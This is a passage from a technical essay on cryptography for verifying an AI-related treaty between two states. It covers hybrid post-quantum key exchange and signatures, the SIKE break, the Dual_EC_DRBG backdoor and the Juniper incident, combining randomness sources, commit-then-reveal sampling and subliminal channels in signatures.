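X25519 does not have this property. For example, it ignores the top bit of the 32-byte value it receives, so flipping that bit gives a different ciphertext with the same secret. X-Wing therefore has to include the X25519 ciphertext.

| | X25519MLKEM768 | X-Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's message | 1,216 bytes | 1,216 bytes |
| Sender's reply | 1,120 bytes | 1,120 bytes |
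| Combiner's output | 64 bytes, which TLS processes further | 32-byte key |
| ML-KEM ciphertext | enters through the transcript | left out |
| X25519 ciphertext | enters through the transcript | included in the hash |
| Suitable for | TLS 1.3 | any protocol that can use a KEM |

X-Wing's shortcut is specific to its components. *Starfighters* (Connolly, Hövelmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions for checking whether another KEM can use it. A state that wants to swap in a national algorithm would have to check those conditions or return to the general method, which hashes everything. X-Wing also relies on SHA3-256 whichever component survives, and ML-KEM uses functions from the same family. This is a reasonable risk because the published attacks are far from breaking SHA-3, but the second component does not reduce it.

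### Adoption

Hybrid key exchange has spread quickly because browser makers and large network operators could switch it on without users doing anything. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 131 and in Firefox from version 132. Cloudflare (2025), which handles web traffic for many sites, reported in late October 2025 that post-quantum encryption protected most of the human traffic on its network. By December 2026, the share had reached 73% of human connections, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) notes that ML-KEM also protects remote logins over SSH and messages in Signal and iMessage.

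X-Wing is at an earlier stage. IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, still listed it as a draft in March.

The 73% figure covers only connections between users and Cloudflare. As GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains, Cloudflare may have to fetch the page from another server over a separate connection, which may use a different key exchange method. The connections counted in the 73% also use classical certificates to prove the website's identity. Replacing those certificates is less urgent for secrecy, because nobody can impersonate a server in a conversation that has already ended.

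### SIKE

SIKE is the clearest test of the hybrid idea so far. It was a post-quantum KEM based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, and attracted interest because its keys were unusually short. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tried it together with X25519 in live connections from test versions of Chrome. Stebila and colleagues cite two drafts that would have combined SIKE or its predecessor, SIDH, with an elliptic-curve exchange in TLS.

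SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's selection process on July 5, 2022, and was broken less than four weeks later. The attack, described in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), exploited extra information in the public keys. Besides a curve, each side had to publish where its secret map sends certain points, because the other side needed this information to compute the shared secret. With a theorem from 1997, an attacker could use it to test guesses at small parts of the secret map and so recover the map piece by piece.

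The best general attack until then took about 2^108 steps for the smallest version, SIKEp434. The new one took about 62 minutes on one processor core, according to a passage quoted on NIST's mailing list on July 30 (Doge Protocol, 2022, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* identifies the processor as an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, an ordinary server chip then about nine years old. Larger keys hardly helped, since the attack took about 2, 8 and 20 hours on the three larger versions (Sutherland, 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*).

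Anyone who recorded the connections from the 2019 trial can now work out the SIKE secret in each of them. But the encryption keys also depend on the X25519 secret, so the attacker still has to break X25519. If the trial had used SIKE alone, the attacker could have read a thousand recorded connections after about a thousand hours of processor time, or less than a day on a 64-core machine. Replacing SIKE in 2022 would not have protected those connections, because they had already been recorded.

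However, the hybrid no longer protects the recorded connections from future quantum computers, which was the trial's purpose. Those connections are now exactly as safe as if the browsers had used X25519 alone.

SIKE also failed with much less warning than SHA-1. Cryptographers had studied the underlying method since 2011, and some had found attacks on unusual variants, but nothing suggested that a single processor core could break the standard version. The states therefore could not count on replacing a failed KEM in time.

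### Reports that must stay secret

The key exchange must resist attack for as long as the data it protects remains sensitive. If State A's reports remain sensitive for 20 years, a connection made in 2027 must withstand attacks until 2047. If the two states switch to a better algorithm in 2035, connections made in 2034 still depend on the old one until 2054. The states should therefore choose components that they expect to remain secure for the full period of secrecy, even if they plan to replace them much sooner.

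Bindel and colleagues model this situation with an attacker who has only ordinary computers while the system is running and gets a quantum computer after losing access to the system. By then the attacker can no longer submit altered ciphertexts and has to work from the recording. This limit holds only if State B has already destroyed its secret keys. If its system keeps one key pair for years, a thief who copies the secret keys in 2040 can decrypt the recorded reports without breaking any algorithm. Both sides should generate new keys for every connection and delete them afterwards. Even at one connection a minute, this would add only about 3.3 megabytes of key exchange data per day.

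TLS 1.3 is probably the best basis for a live channel, because its transcript and hybrid key exchange have had more scrutiny than anything the two states could design themselves. But browsers have to stay compatible with old equipment, so they normally fall back to a classical exchange if a server does not support the hybrid. The treaty software should end the connection instead.

RFC 10024 also defines a larger hybrid for high-security use, which combines the curve P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 and takes 1,665 bytes in each direction. The extra thousand bytes are well worth it for secrets that must last decades, particularly given the US National Security Agency's December 2026 advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads that advice as suggesting that 256-bit curves such as X25519 are weaker than cryptographers believed.

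Reports may also pass through intermediaries, such as a satellite operator or an international secretariat. A hybrid key exchange on the first leg does not protect the second, and each intermediary that decrypts and re-encrypts a report can read it. State A could avoid this by encrypting each report for State B as soon as State A's reviewers release it. X-Wing suits this better than the TLS hybrid because the report may be stored along the way and the two states need not be online at the same time. State B would sign and publish a fresh set of public keys in advance, and delete each secret key after reading the report encrypted to it.

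Two governments can also add protections that a browser cannot. Giacon and colleagues' combiner accepts any number of KEMs, so the states could include a third that does not use lattices, such as Classic McEliece, which relies on error-correcting codes. Its public keys are at least 261,120 bytes, about four times what a TLS key exchange message can carry, but that size is not a problem for a channel between two governments.

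The states could also exchange a long random key by courier. TLS 1.3 can mix such a key into its key derivation before it adds the hybrid secret. An attacker would then have to obtain the courier's key and also break every public-key component of the hybrid. The two states would have to replace the shared key regularly and destroy old copies, because the longer a key is kept, the more time a thief has to find it.

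## Hybrid signatures

An eavesdropper gains little from storing old signatures, so websites can replace their signature algorithms later than their key exchange. State A's monitoring devices may not have that option, because engineers often cannot change a signing key built into a chip. A device installed in 2027 needs signatures that will still be hard to forge in the 2040s.

No single signature algorithm is certain to stay secure for the life of a treaty. A large quantum computer could break Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve signature. ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, is based on module lattices and is much newer. *Hybrid Signature Spectrums* (Bindel, Hale and colleagues, RFC 9955, 2026) reports that by 2023 researchers had broken 36% of the post-quantum proposals that NIST selected for the second round of its competition. A hybrid signature combines a traditional algorithm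 such as Ed25519 with a post-quantum one such as ML-DSA.

### Side by side, nested or composite

Bindel, Herath and colleagues (2017), in *Transitioning to a Quantum-Resistant Public Key Infrastructure*, compare several constructions. The simplest puts two independent signatures side by side:

σ₁ = Sign₁(m), σ₂ = Sign₂(m)

As with one-way functions, anyone with a method for forging such pairs can forge both kinds of signature. To attack a victim's Ed25519 key, they combine it with an ML-DSA key pair of their own. Whenever the method needs a sample signature, they get the Ed25519 half from the victim and compute the ML-DSA half themselves. Any forged pair then contains a forged Ed25519 signature. The same attack works on ML-DSA with the roles of the two schemes swapped.

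In a nested signature, the second signature also covers the first:

σ₁ = Sign₁(m), σ₂ = Sign₂(m ‖ σ₁)

This nested signature is as hard to forge as the pair. The outer signature must cover m as well as σ₁. If it covered only σ₁, anyone who could make σ₁ valid for a different message could reuse σ₂ unchanged, and the second algorithm would add no protection.

Another version of nesting works with both old and new software. The inner signature, σ₁, covers a message m₁, and the outer one covers m₁, σ₁ and a further message m₂. Old software checks m₁ and ignores the rest. If the outer algorithm fails, however, nothing protects m₂.

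A composite combines two signature algorithms into one, with a single public key, signature and name. The cryptographic library runs both checks and returns a single yes or no, so protocols designed for one signature need no changes.

### The verifier's rule

A hybrid signature is as strong as its better component only if the verifier requires both signatures. If the verifier accepts either, an attacker only has to forge the weaker one. If each algorithm has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that forgery becomes possible is 19% when either signature is accepted, compared with 10% for a single algorithm.

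Offices may end up following the second rule for compatibility, though nobody would choose it for security. If State A's devices start using hybrids before every office has new software, the old software will check the Ed25519 signature and skip the other. RFC 9955 explains that an office using the old software loses the hybrid's protection, even though an office that checks both signatures on the same reading keeps it. The agreement should therefore specify the rule for everyone who checks readings. Composite ML-DSA, the main standard for hybrid signatures, requires software to reject a signature unless both halves are valid.

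### Stripping a signature

A strict rule for hybrids is not enough if some verifiers also accept ordinary signatures. Suppose State A's devices sign treaty readings with Ed25519 and ML-DSA side by side, but sign calibration data with the same Ed25519 key alone. State A reviews all data before forwarding it, so it can remove the ML-DSA signature from a reading and pass the reading off as calibration data, without breaking either algorithm. The Ed25519 signature is still valid, so State B's calibration software accepts the reading.

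The usual defence is a label that both algorithms sign together with the message:

σ₁ = Sign₁(label ‖ m), σ₂ = Sign₂(label ‖ m)

The label might read "treaty reading, two signatures required". If State A presents m with σ₁ alone, the check fails, because σ₁ is valid only for label ‖ m. State A could present the whole string label ‖ m as calibration data, and the signature would be valid. But software that reads the label will reject the record, and an auditor can discover the trick later.

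Nesting without labels protects only the outer signature in this way. If the outer signature is presented alone, it verifies against m ‖ σ₁, and the leftover σ₁ is evidence that something is missing. The inner signature looks like any ordinary signature on m, so it carries no sign that an outer signature was removed.

*Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure and CMS* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2025) has both algorithms sign a string that begins with the text "CompositeAlgorithmSignatures2025" and a label for the pair of algorithms. ML-DSA also receives the label through a separate input called the context string. An ordinary ML-DSA verifier normally uses an empty context string, so it rejects an ML-DSA signature stripped from the composite. Such verifiers are likely to become common, since *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues,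 2025) standardised ML-DSA on its own for certificates. Ordinary Ed25519 has no context string, so its signature depends on the text at the start of the message for protection against stripping.

Labels do not stop someone who can forge one of the component signatures. If a quantum computer breaks Ed25519 in 2038, State A can sign any calibration record and leave out the label. The defence is to ensure that no verifier accepts the device's Ed25519 key by itself. Ounsworth and colleagues forbid any use of the component keys outside the composite, and a certificate that lists both keys together makes this rule easier to enforce. The mathematics does not enforce the rule, however, so one office that ignores it makes the attack possible.

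### Signatures that cannot be separated

RFC 9955 ranks hybrid signatures by how well they resist separation:

| Level | What happens if someone strips one signature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No non-separability | An ordinary verifier accepts the other and sees no trace | Two signatures without a label |
| Weak non-separability | An ordinary verifier may accept the other, but evidence remains | Two signatures with a label |
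| Strong non-separability | Ordinary verifiers reject what is left | Signatures with shared internal values |
| Strong non-separability with simultaneous verification | As above, and a verifier cannot finish checking one component without the other | Fully fused signatures |

Simultaneous verification helps when the attacker can interfere with the verifier. Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to make it skip the second of two checks, for instance by suddenly changing its voltage. This attack fails against simultaneous verification because there is no separate second check to skip.

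*Silithium* (Devevey, Roméas and Guerreau, 2026) proposes a fused signature that combines ML-DSA with a Schnorr signature, a relative of Ed25519. The scheme uses an elliptic curve, but powers of 2 modulo 23 show the idea. The exponents can be reduced modulo 11 because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

1. The signer has a secret number d = 3 and publishes P = 2³ = 8.
2. To sign a message, the signer picks a random number k = 5 and computes R = 2⁵ = 9.
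3. The signer signs the message with ML-DSA and puts R and P in the context string. The first bytes of the ML-DSA signature serve as a number c, say 4.
4. The signer computes x = k + c·d = 17, which is 6 modulo 11, and adds x to the ML-DSA signature.

The verifier reads c from the ML-DSA signature and computes R = 2⁶ / 8⁴ = 18 / 2 = 9. It then checks the ML-DSA signature with this R in the context string. If x is wrong, the verifier gets a different R and the ML-DSA check fails, so one check covers both components. An ordinary Schnorr signature works the same way except that c is a hash of R and the message.

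An attacker has to break both ML-DSA and the discrete logarithm problem to forge a Silithium signature. The version based on ML-DSA-65 and the curve P-384 adds 48 bytes to the ML-DSA signature, compared with 96 for a separate ECDSA signature on the same curve. This saves 1.4% of the total signature size, so resistance to separation is a better reason to use Silithium than size.

That resistance is weaker in the July 2026 draft than in the original design, which Devevey, Guerreau and Roméas (2026) presented in *Compact, Efficient and Non-Separable Hybrid Signatures*. The original mixes the classical public key into ML-DSA's internal calculations, which some ML-DSA software does not allow. The draft uses the context string instead, so it works with any ML-DSA software. But the ML-DSA half is then a valid signature for anyone who accepts arbitrary context strings, so a device that also uses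 its ML-DSA key alone needs strict rules about context strings.

### A second signature on the same reading

Ordinary unforgeability means nobody without the secret key can sign a message the device never signed. Strong unforgeability also prevents them from producing a new signature on a message the device did sign. ML-DSA is designed to be strongly unforgeable, but ECDSA, the algorithm in the test-ban stations, lacks this property. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and anyone can replace s with q − s, where q is a public constant, to get another valid signature on the same message.

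An altered signature can cause problems even though the message stays the same. Suppose State B's archive identifies each reading by a hash of the reading and its signature together. A copy with an altered signature has a different hash, so the archive might count it as a second reading, or inspectors might suspect tampering. *Hybrid Digital Signatures with Strong Unforgeability* (Prabel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions replayed messages and duplicate receipts.

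Composite ML-DSA offers only ordinary unforgeability against quantum attackers, even though ML-DSA alone offers strong unforgeability. Suppose a device signs a message and issues the pair (s₁, s₂), where s₁ is the classical signature and s₂ is the ML-DSA signature. An attacker who has broken the classical algorithm can make another classical signature s₁* on the same message and present (s₁*, s₂), a valid pair that the device never issued.

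A similar attack can work even if both algorithms are sound. If a device signs the same reading twice and both algorithms use fresh random numbers, it issues two different pairs, (s₁, s₂) and (t₁, t₂). Anyone can then combine s₁ with t₂ to make a valid pair that the device never issued. Ed25519 prevents this because it derives its internal number from the key and the message, so a device always produces the same Ed25519 signature for a given reading.

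A verifier cannot check how an Ed25519 signer chose the internal number used in a signature, so anyone who has the secret key can choose a different number and obtain a different valid signature. Prabel and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken when they write that Ed25519 signatures remain unique even after a quantum computer has recovered the key.

The paper's main proposal solves the problem by nesting. ML-DSA signs the labelled message together with s₁, so a new s₁ requires a new ML-DSA signature. The device therefore can't compute the two signatures in parallel. Silithium is also strongly unforgeable as long as ML-DSA is. But State A and State B can avoid the problem more simply by identifying each reading by its device and message number, in which case a composite is good enough.

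### Standards and sizes

The IETF approved composite ML-DSA for certificates on April 22, 2026 (*Protocol Action*, 2026). The standard combines ML-DSA with RSA, ECDSA, Ed25519 or its larger relative Ed448, and is meant for uses where ordinary unforgeability is acceptable. Many participants wanted fewer combinations, but every combination had supporters. In September, Prabel and colleagues still cited the document as a draft. The IETF has also approved a companion document for signed files and messages. Prabel, Sun and colleagues are preparing another, *PQ/T Hybrid Composite Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026), for two data formats, including CBOR, which is common in small devices.

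Engineers disagree about whether composites are necessary. The IETF's *Document Action* describes a dispute over a document on using ML-DSA alone in TLS. Some participants wanted the IETF to recommend composites instead, or not to publish the document at all. After about 275 messages, supporters of publication outnumbered opponents four to one, and the IETF approved the document. Silithium and the nested scheme are still individual proposals.

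The table compares sizes in bytes. It includes the compact version of SLH-DSA, a post-quantum signature whose security depends only on hash functions. The version shown has about the same security level as ML-DSA-65. The last column assumes one signature a minute.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Signatures per device per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 34 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 1.7 GB |
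| SLH-DSA-SHA2-192s | 48 | 16,224 | 8.5 GB |
| Composite of ML-DSA-65 and Ed25519 | 1,984 | 3,373 | 1.8 GB |
| Silithium65-P-384 | 2,001 | 3,357 | 1.8 GB |

The composite's key and signature are the two components' keys and signatures joined together. Adding Ed25519 to a device that already uses ML-DSA makes each signature only 2% longer. If SLH-DSA's much larger signatures are acceptable for some purposes, the devices could reduce the amount of signature data by collecting an hour of readings in a Merkle tree and signing only the root. This would cut the data from 8.5 gigabytes a year to about 140 megabytes, though State B would have to wait up to an hour for a signature.

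### One hash under both signatures

Composite ML-DSA hashes the message first, and both algorithms sign the result. Each combination uses one hash function for this step and includes it in its name, as in MLDSA44-Ed25519-SHA512 from IETF's *Composite ML-DSA CMS* (2026). The second signature does not help if that hash function fails.

For example, a device might sign a program to certify that State A's chips are running it. If State A can find collisions in SHA-512, it can have the device sign a permitted training program with the same hash as a forbidden one. Both signatures in the hybrid will then also be valid for the forbidden program.

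The hybrid would work better if each algorithm signed the labelled record directly, without the shared step. It would then use two different hash functions with little extra computation, because Ed25519 already uses SHA-512 internally and ML-DSA uses SHAKE256, from the SHA-3 family. The January 2025 draft by Ounsworth and colleagues still included a mode that worked this way.

States that want to use the standard composite can give it H₁(m) ‖ H₂(m) as the message. State A would then have to find a collision between two 64-byte strings that are hashes of records it can use. This is much harder than finding an ordinary collision, but the construction does not guarantee security if SHA-512 fails completely.

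### Keys fixed in hardware

The factory may give a monitoring chip a root key that nobody can change afterwards. This key usually signs certificates for working keys, which in turn sign the readings. State B checks the whole chain.

If the working keys are hybrid but the root key uses only ECDSA, the hybrid adds no protection against a break of ECDSA. A forger can generate a new pair of working keys, forge the root's signature on a certificate for them, and then sign false readings with both algorithms. The root and every certificate between it and the reading must therefore also be hybrid. The root key signs so rarely that it could use SLH-DSA even if the working keys cannot. In 2017, Bindel, Herath and colleagues found that only some of the software they tested could handle certificates much above 10 kilobytes, but two governments can write their own software to accept larger ones.

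Many chips also contain a permanent public key for checking software updates. The code that performs this check may be permanent too, in which case the chip cannot switch to a new algorithm if the old one fails. Simultaneous verification is useful here because State A physically possesses the chip and may want to load unapproved software.

The states may have to use existing chips whose root keys are purely classical. While the classical algorithm is still secure, the root key can sign a certificate for a new ML-DSA key, and a timestamp can prove that it was signed before the algorithm was broken. But the new secret key has to be kept in ordinary memory, which is easier to attack.

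Alternatively, a sealed module next to the chip could add the second signature. Ounsworth and colleagues allow the two secret keys to be kept in separate hardware, so State A could build one signer and State B the other, much as in Simmons's chained channels. State B's signature would only authenticate the data its module receives from the chip, and State A would want assurance that the module's signatures contain no hidden messages.

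Switching a device off does not protect its old Ed25519 signatures, because a quantum computer can work out the secret key from the public key. Old readings with a purely classical signature therefore still need dated records to back them up. Bindel, Herath and colleagues construct an artificial scheme in which switching the device off does help. The public key contains a random string encrypted with RSA, and the device reveals its signing key to anyone who asks it to sign that string. An attacker with a quantum computer can decrypt the string, but can use it only while the device is still signing.

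### When one signer fails

If State B requires both signatures, a fault in either signer blocks valid evidence. Composite ML-DSA then returns an error instead of the one signature that succeeded. If each signer independently fails on 0.1% of readings, a device that reports every minute loses about 1,050 readings a year, compared with about 525 with one algorithm. The table shows how the choice of rule affects both risks, again assuming a 10% chance that each algorithm is broken during the treaty.

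| Rule | Chance that forgery becomes possible | Share of valid readings lost |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Both of two | 1% | 0.2% |
| Either of two | 19% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.0003% |

Requiring any two of three signatures is a reasonable compromise if readings are hard to replace. The IETF's composites contain only two algorithms, so the states would have to use three labelled signatures side by side.

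State A could deliberately damage the ML-DSA signer just before a forbidden training run and blame a faulty part. State B's software should not respond by accepting Ed25519 alone, because if State A knew how to forge Ed25519, it could then cause a fault to get false readings accepted. The agreement should instead treat readings signed only with Ed25519 as unconfirmed, set a deadline for repairs, and require independent power measurements for the period those readings cover.

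Inspectors also need to know which signer failed. With two separate signatures, they can see this immediately, while Silithium gives the same error whichever part is wrong. A fused signature therefore suits a chip that checks its own software in State A's data centre. For readings, a labelled pair is probably better, because State B checks them on its own computers and may have to explain to State A why it rejected one.

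## Dual_EC_DRBG and sabotage beneath the combiner

A device that uses two algorithms usually draws the secrets for both from one random number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can compute both sets of secrets without breaking either algorithm. Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator in a US federal standard from 2006, allowed whoever chose its constants to predict its output, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had chosen them.

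### How the backdoor works

An elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, together with a rule for adding points. Adding a point P to itself s times gives the point sP. This is easy to compute, but an ordinary computer cannot feasibly recover s from P and sP. In the formulas below, x(A) is the x-coordinate of a point A.

Dual_EC_DRBG has two fixed public points, P and Q, and keeps a secret number s, its state. In the notation of Shumow and Ferguson's *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, each step works as follows:

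1. Compute r = x(sP).
2. Output x(rQ) without its first 16 bits.
3. Replace the state s with x(rP).

The output nearly reveals the point rQ, but nobody can work back from rQ to r. An attacker doesn't need r, however, because the next state depends only on rP. Suppose the attacker knows a number d such that P = dQ. Multiplying the point rQ by d gives

d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP,

and the x-coordinate of this point is the next state. From there the attacker can compute every later output, just as the device does.

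Powers modulo 23 can stand in for the elliptic-curve points. Let Q = 2 and d = 3, so that P = 2³ = 8. If the state is 4, then r = 8⁴ = 2, the output is 2² = 4, and the next state is 8² = 18. An attacker who knows d and sees the output 4 can compute 4³ = 18, which is the next state.

With the real curve, P-256, the attacker must first guess the 16 missing bits, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 possible x-coordinates. About half belong to no point on the curve, and each of the others belongs to two points that lead to the same next state. About 2^15 = 32,768 candidate states remain, and the attacker can test each against the next output. One step yields 30 bytes, and two more should eliminate nearly all the wrong candidates. In Shumow and Ferguson's experiments, 32 bytes always identified the state.

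Whoever creates the points can pick d first and compute one point from the other. Anyone else would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem on the curve to find d. A large quantum computer could do that, so in the long run the designer would not be the only one who knows d.

Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping about half of each x-coordinate, which would have forced an attacker to guess 128 bits. Cryptographers had already given a different reason to output fewer bits. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that two papers from spring 2006 showed the output was measurably biased. NIST nevertheless standardised the generator that June without changing the number of bits.

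### From warning to withdrawal

Bernstein and colleagues reconstruct the history partly from emails that NIST later released. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret an attacker needs. He added that one could also have derived Q openly, but that NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it in public.

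The standard explained how users could generate their own points, but it advised against doing so, and products needed NSA's points to obtain federal certification. A revision in March 2007 also made the backdoor more useful. The 2006 version let a device mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request, which often broke the link between one output and the next state. The revision restored the link by adding a state update at the end of each request. The update was officially meant to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have protected those outputs without helping an attacker.

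Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, presented the attack at a conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, because they didn't know how Q was chosen. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number.

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described an NSA programme to weaken commercial cryptography. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its BSAFE software. NIST advised against the generator immediately after the September reports and removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014. The final revision completed the removal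 in 2015, eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning, and kept NIST's other three generators. Nobody outside NSA has shown that the agency kept d, but users had no way to rule it out.

### Attacks on real software

An eavesdropper can use a generator's output only if some of it becomes public. TLS, for example, sends random values unencrypted when setting up a connection, and may draw its secret keys from the same generator. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, measured how much work an attack on real TLS software would take. They didn't know d for the official points, so they modified each program to use their own points.

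| TLS software | What the attacker has to work with | Longest attack time on 16 processors |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | At least one complete 30-byte output block | 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 28 bytes, which leave 32 bits to guess | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | 28 bytes from an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | A partly altered value from a single connection | 3 hours |
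| OpenSSL, after a repair | 32 bytes, but the software also mixes in the time, a counter and a process number | 1 second if only the time is uncertain, otherwise 83 minutes or more |

OpenSSL needed a repair because certification had approved a version with a bug that shut the generator down as soon as it started.

The attacks also recovered long-term signing keys. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number for a single signature can compute the signing key. The test-ban stations sign with ECDSA, so if a station's generator were predictable, one signature could let the attacker forge all later data, even if the station had created its signing key with a sound generator.

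### Juniper's changed constant

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between the offices of companies and government agencies. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the devices' operating system. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) compared old and new versions of the software and found that someone had replaced Q.

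Juniper had added Dual_EC_DRBG in 2008, using its own Q, whose origin it has never explained. ScreenOS was supposed to pass the output through a second generator, X9.31, which would have hidden the raw values that the attack needs. This was a combiner of a kind, but it never worked. As Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) explain in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the loop that ran X9.31 shared a counter with the routine that ran Dual_EC_DRBG. That routine set the counter to its final value, so the loop ended before it began. This left 32 bytes of raw Dual_EC_DRBG output where the result from X9.31 should have been.

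The same release lengthened the random values that the devices sent in the clear from 20 bytes to 32. This reduced what an attacker had to guess from 96 bits to 16, the minimum for this attack. Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted test connections, each from a recording of that connection alone.

In 2012 the intruder had to replace only the x-coordinate of Q and the expected answer in the self-test, because Juniper's software already contained everything else the attack required. For about three years, anyone who knew the d for the new Q could read traffic, while knowing the d for Juniper's original Q no longer gave access. Juniper first responded by restoring its original Q, and only later agreed to remove the generator.

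Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Former employees also told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual_EC_DRBG. If both accounts are right, a weakness that the United States had promoted served China against Juniper customers that included the US government. A state tempted to plant a backdoor in treaty equipment should consider the risk that a rival will use it against that state.

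### Why a hybrid does not help

Suppose State A and State B protect their reports with X25519MLKEM768, and State A's system has a random number generator that a third state can predict. State A's system connects as the client, so it generates an X25519 secret and an ML-KEM key pair. The third state uses the public random values in the connection setup to find the generator's internal state, then runs the generator forward and computes both secrets. Both algorithms are intact, but the hybrid takes hardly more work to defeat than X25519 alone would with the same generator.

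Even a good generator on State B's side cannot prevent this. Either side can compute both shared secrets from its own random choices and the messages it receives, so an eavesdropper who knows one side's choices can do the same. Both sides therefore need sound generators. The proofs for hybrid key exchange are still correct, because they assume that the components generate their keys independently and at random.

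A separate generator for each component would restore the protection, since predicting one would reveal only one secret. Checkoway and colleagues also suggest hashing random values before making them public, or drawing public and secret values from separate generators. A secret key delivered by courier adds a further barrier. Some NetScreen connections derived their keys partly from a shared password, so an attacker had to find the password as well as predict the generator.

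### Constants and combined sources

Dual_EC_DRBG would have been much safer if its designers had derived Q from a public text by a fixed procedure such as hashing. They would then have had to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find d, and trying many texts would not have made this easier.

For other constants, a public derivation proves less. Suppose one elliptic curve in a million has a weakness that only the designer knows. The designer can try a million plausible derivations and publish the one that gives a weak curve. Twenty harmless-looking choices with two options each, such as which hash function to use or how to order the bytes, allow more than a million derivations. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) shows that the computation needed for this kind of sabotage depends on which curves the public is prepared to accept. A public derivation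 also protects only devices that use the published constant. The NetScreen devices did not, so inspectors would have to check the constant in each device.

Avoiding generators with such constants is simpler. The three that NIST still recommends use hash functions or block ciphers and have no pair of points that could conceal a d.

The states can also combine several sources of randomness. If a is a uniformly random string and b comes from any source independent of a, then a ⊕ b is uniformly random. An attacker who knows that b is 0110 still considers all sixteen values of a ⊕ b equally likely, because all sixteen values of a are. XOR is therefore a robust combiner for randomness, since it needs only one good source.

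NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) includes a design of this type, which XORs the output of a physical noise source with that of a deterministic generator. If the noise becomes predictable after a few years, the generator still protects the output, provided it started from a good secret seed. But if the same noise source supplied the seed and was faulty from the beginning, both parts fail. A treaty device should therefore have at least two noise sources of different design.

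Each state could supply one source. Neither state should know a monitoring device's signing key, because a state that knew it could forge readings. If the device XORs a string from State A's source with one from State B's, and neither source leaks the other's string, neither state can work out the key.

This fails if one source can read the other's string before producing its own. Suppose State A's source delivers 1011 and State B wants the result to be 0001. State B's malicious source reads 1011 and delivers 1010, since 1011 ⊕ 1010 = 0001. The final string looks random to State A, although State B chose it.

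Hashing the two strings together instead of XORing them only limits the damage. A malicious source that sees the other string first can try about a million strings of its own until the first 20 bits of the hash are the ones it wants, which takes a modern processor about a second. Controlling even those few bits can be dangerous, because attackers can reconstruct an ECDSA signing key if they know a few bits of the secret number in each of many signatures. The hardware must therefore make each source fix its string before it receives any information about the other.

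### Commit, then reveal

Two states that communicate at a distance can enforce this order with a commitment. Suppose they need a random number to select the records for the 2042 inspection:

1. State B picks a random string b and publishes a commitment to it.
2. State A picks a random string a and publishes it.
3. State B opens its commitment, and both states compute a ⊕ b.

State A has to choose a without knowing b, and State B can't change b after seeing a. The result is random if either state chose its string at random, provided that the commitment is hiding and binding. State B could use the two-hash commitment described earlier, so that it could not change b by breaking only one of the hash functions.

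The state that opens the commitment learns the result first and can refuse to continue. If State A had this role, it could refuse in order to avoid being caught. Suppose one of a thousand records is incriminating and the inspectors draw a hundred, which gives them a 10% chance of finding it. If State A can claim a technical fault and demand a second draw whenever the first includes the bad record, the chance falls to 1%. State B should therefore open last, and the agreement should specify what happens if it refuses, since State B might also want to repeat a draw until it gets particular records.

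If both states commit before either reveals anything, State A could publish a copy of State B's commitment, wait for State B to open it, and then reveal the same string. The XOR of the two strings would be zero. Including each state's name in its commitment prevents this.

Commit-then-reveal works well for sampling and public constants. Both states know the result, so they cannot use it directly as a device's secret key.

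### Messages hidden in signatures

A sound random number generator does not help if the device does not use its output. When a signature requires a random number, the software can substitute one that carries a message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He worked on seismic stations whose Soviet hosts had to be assured that nothing was hidden in the data.

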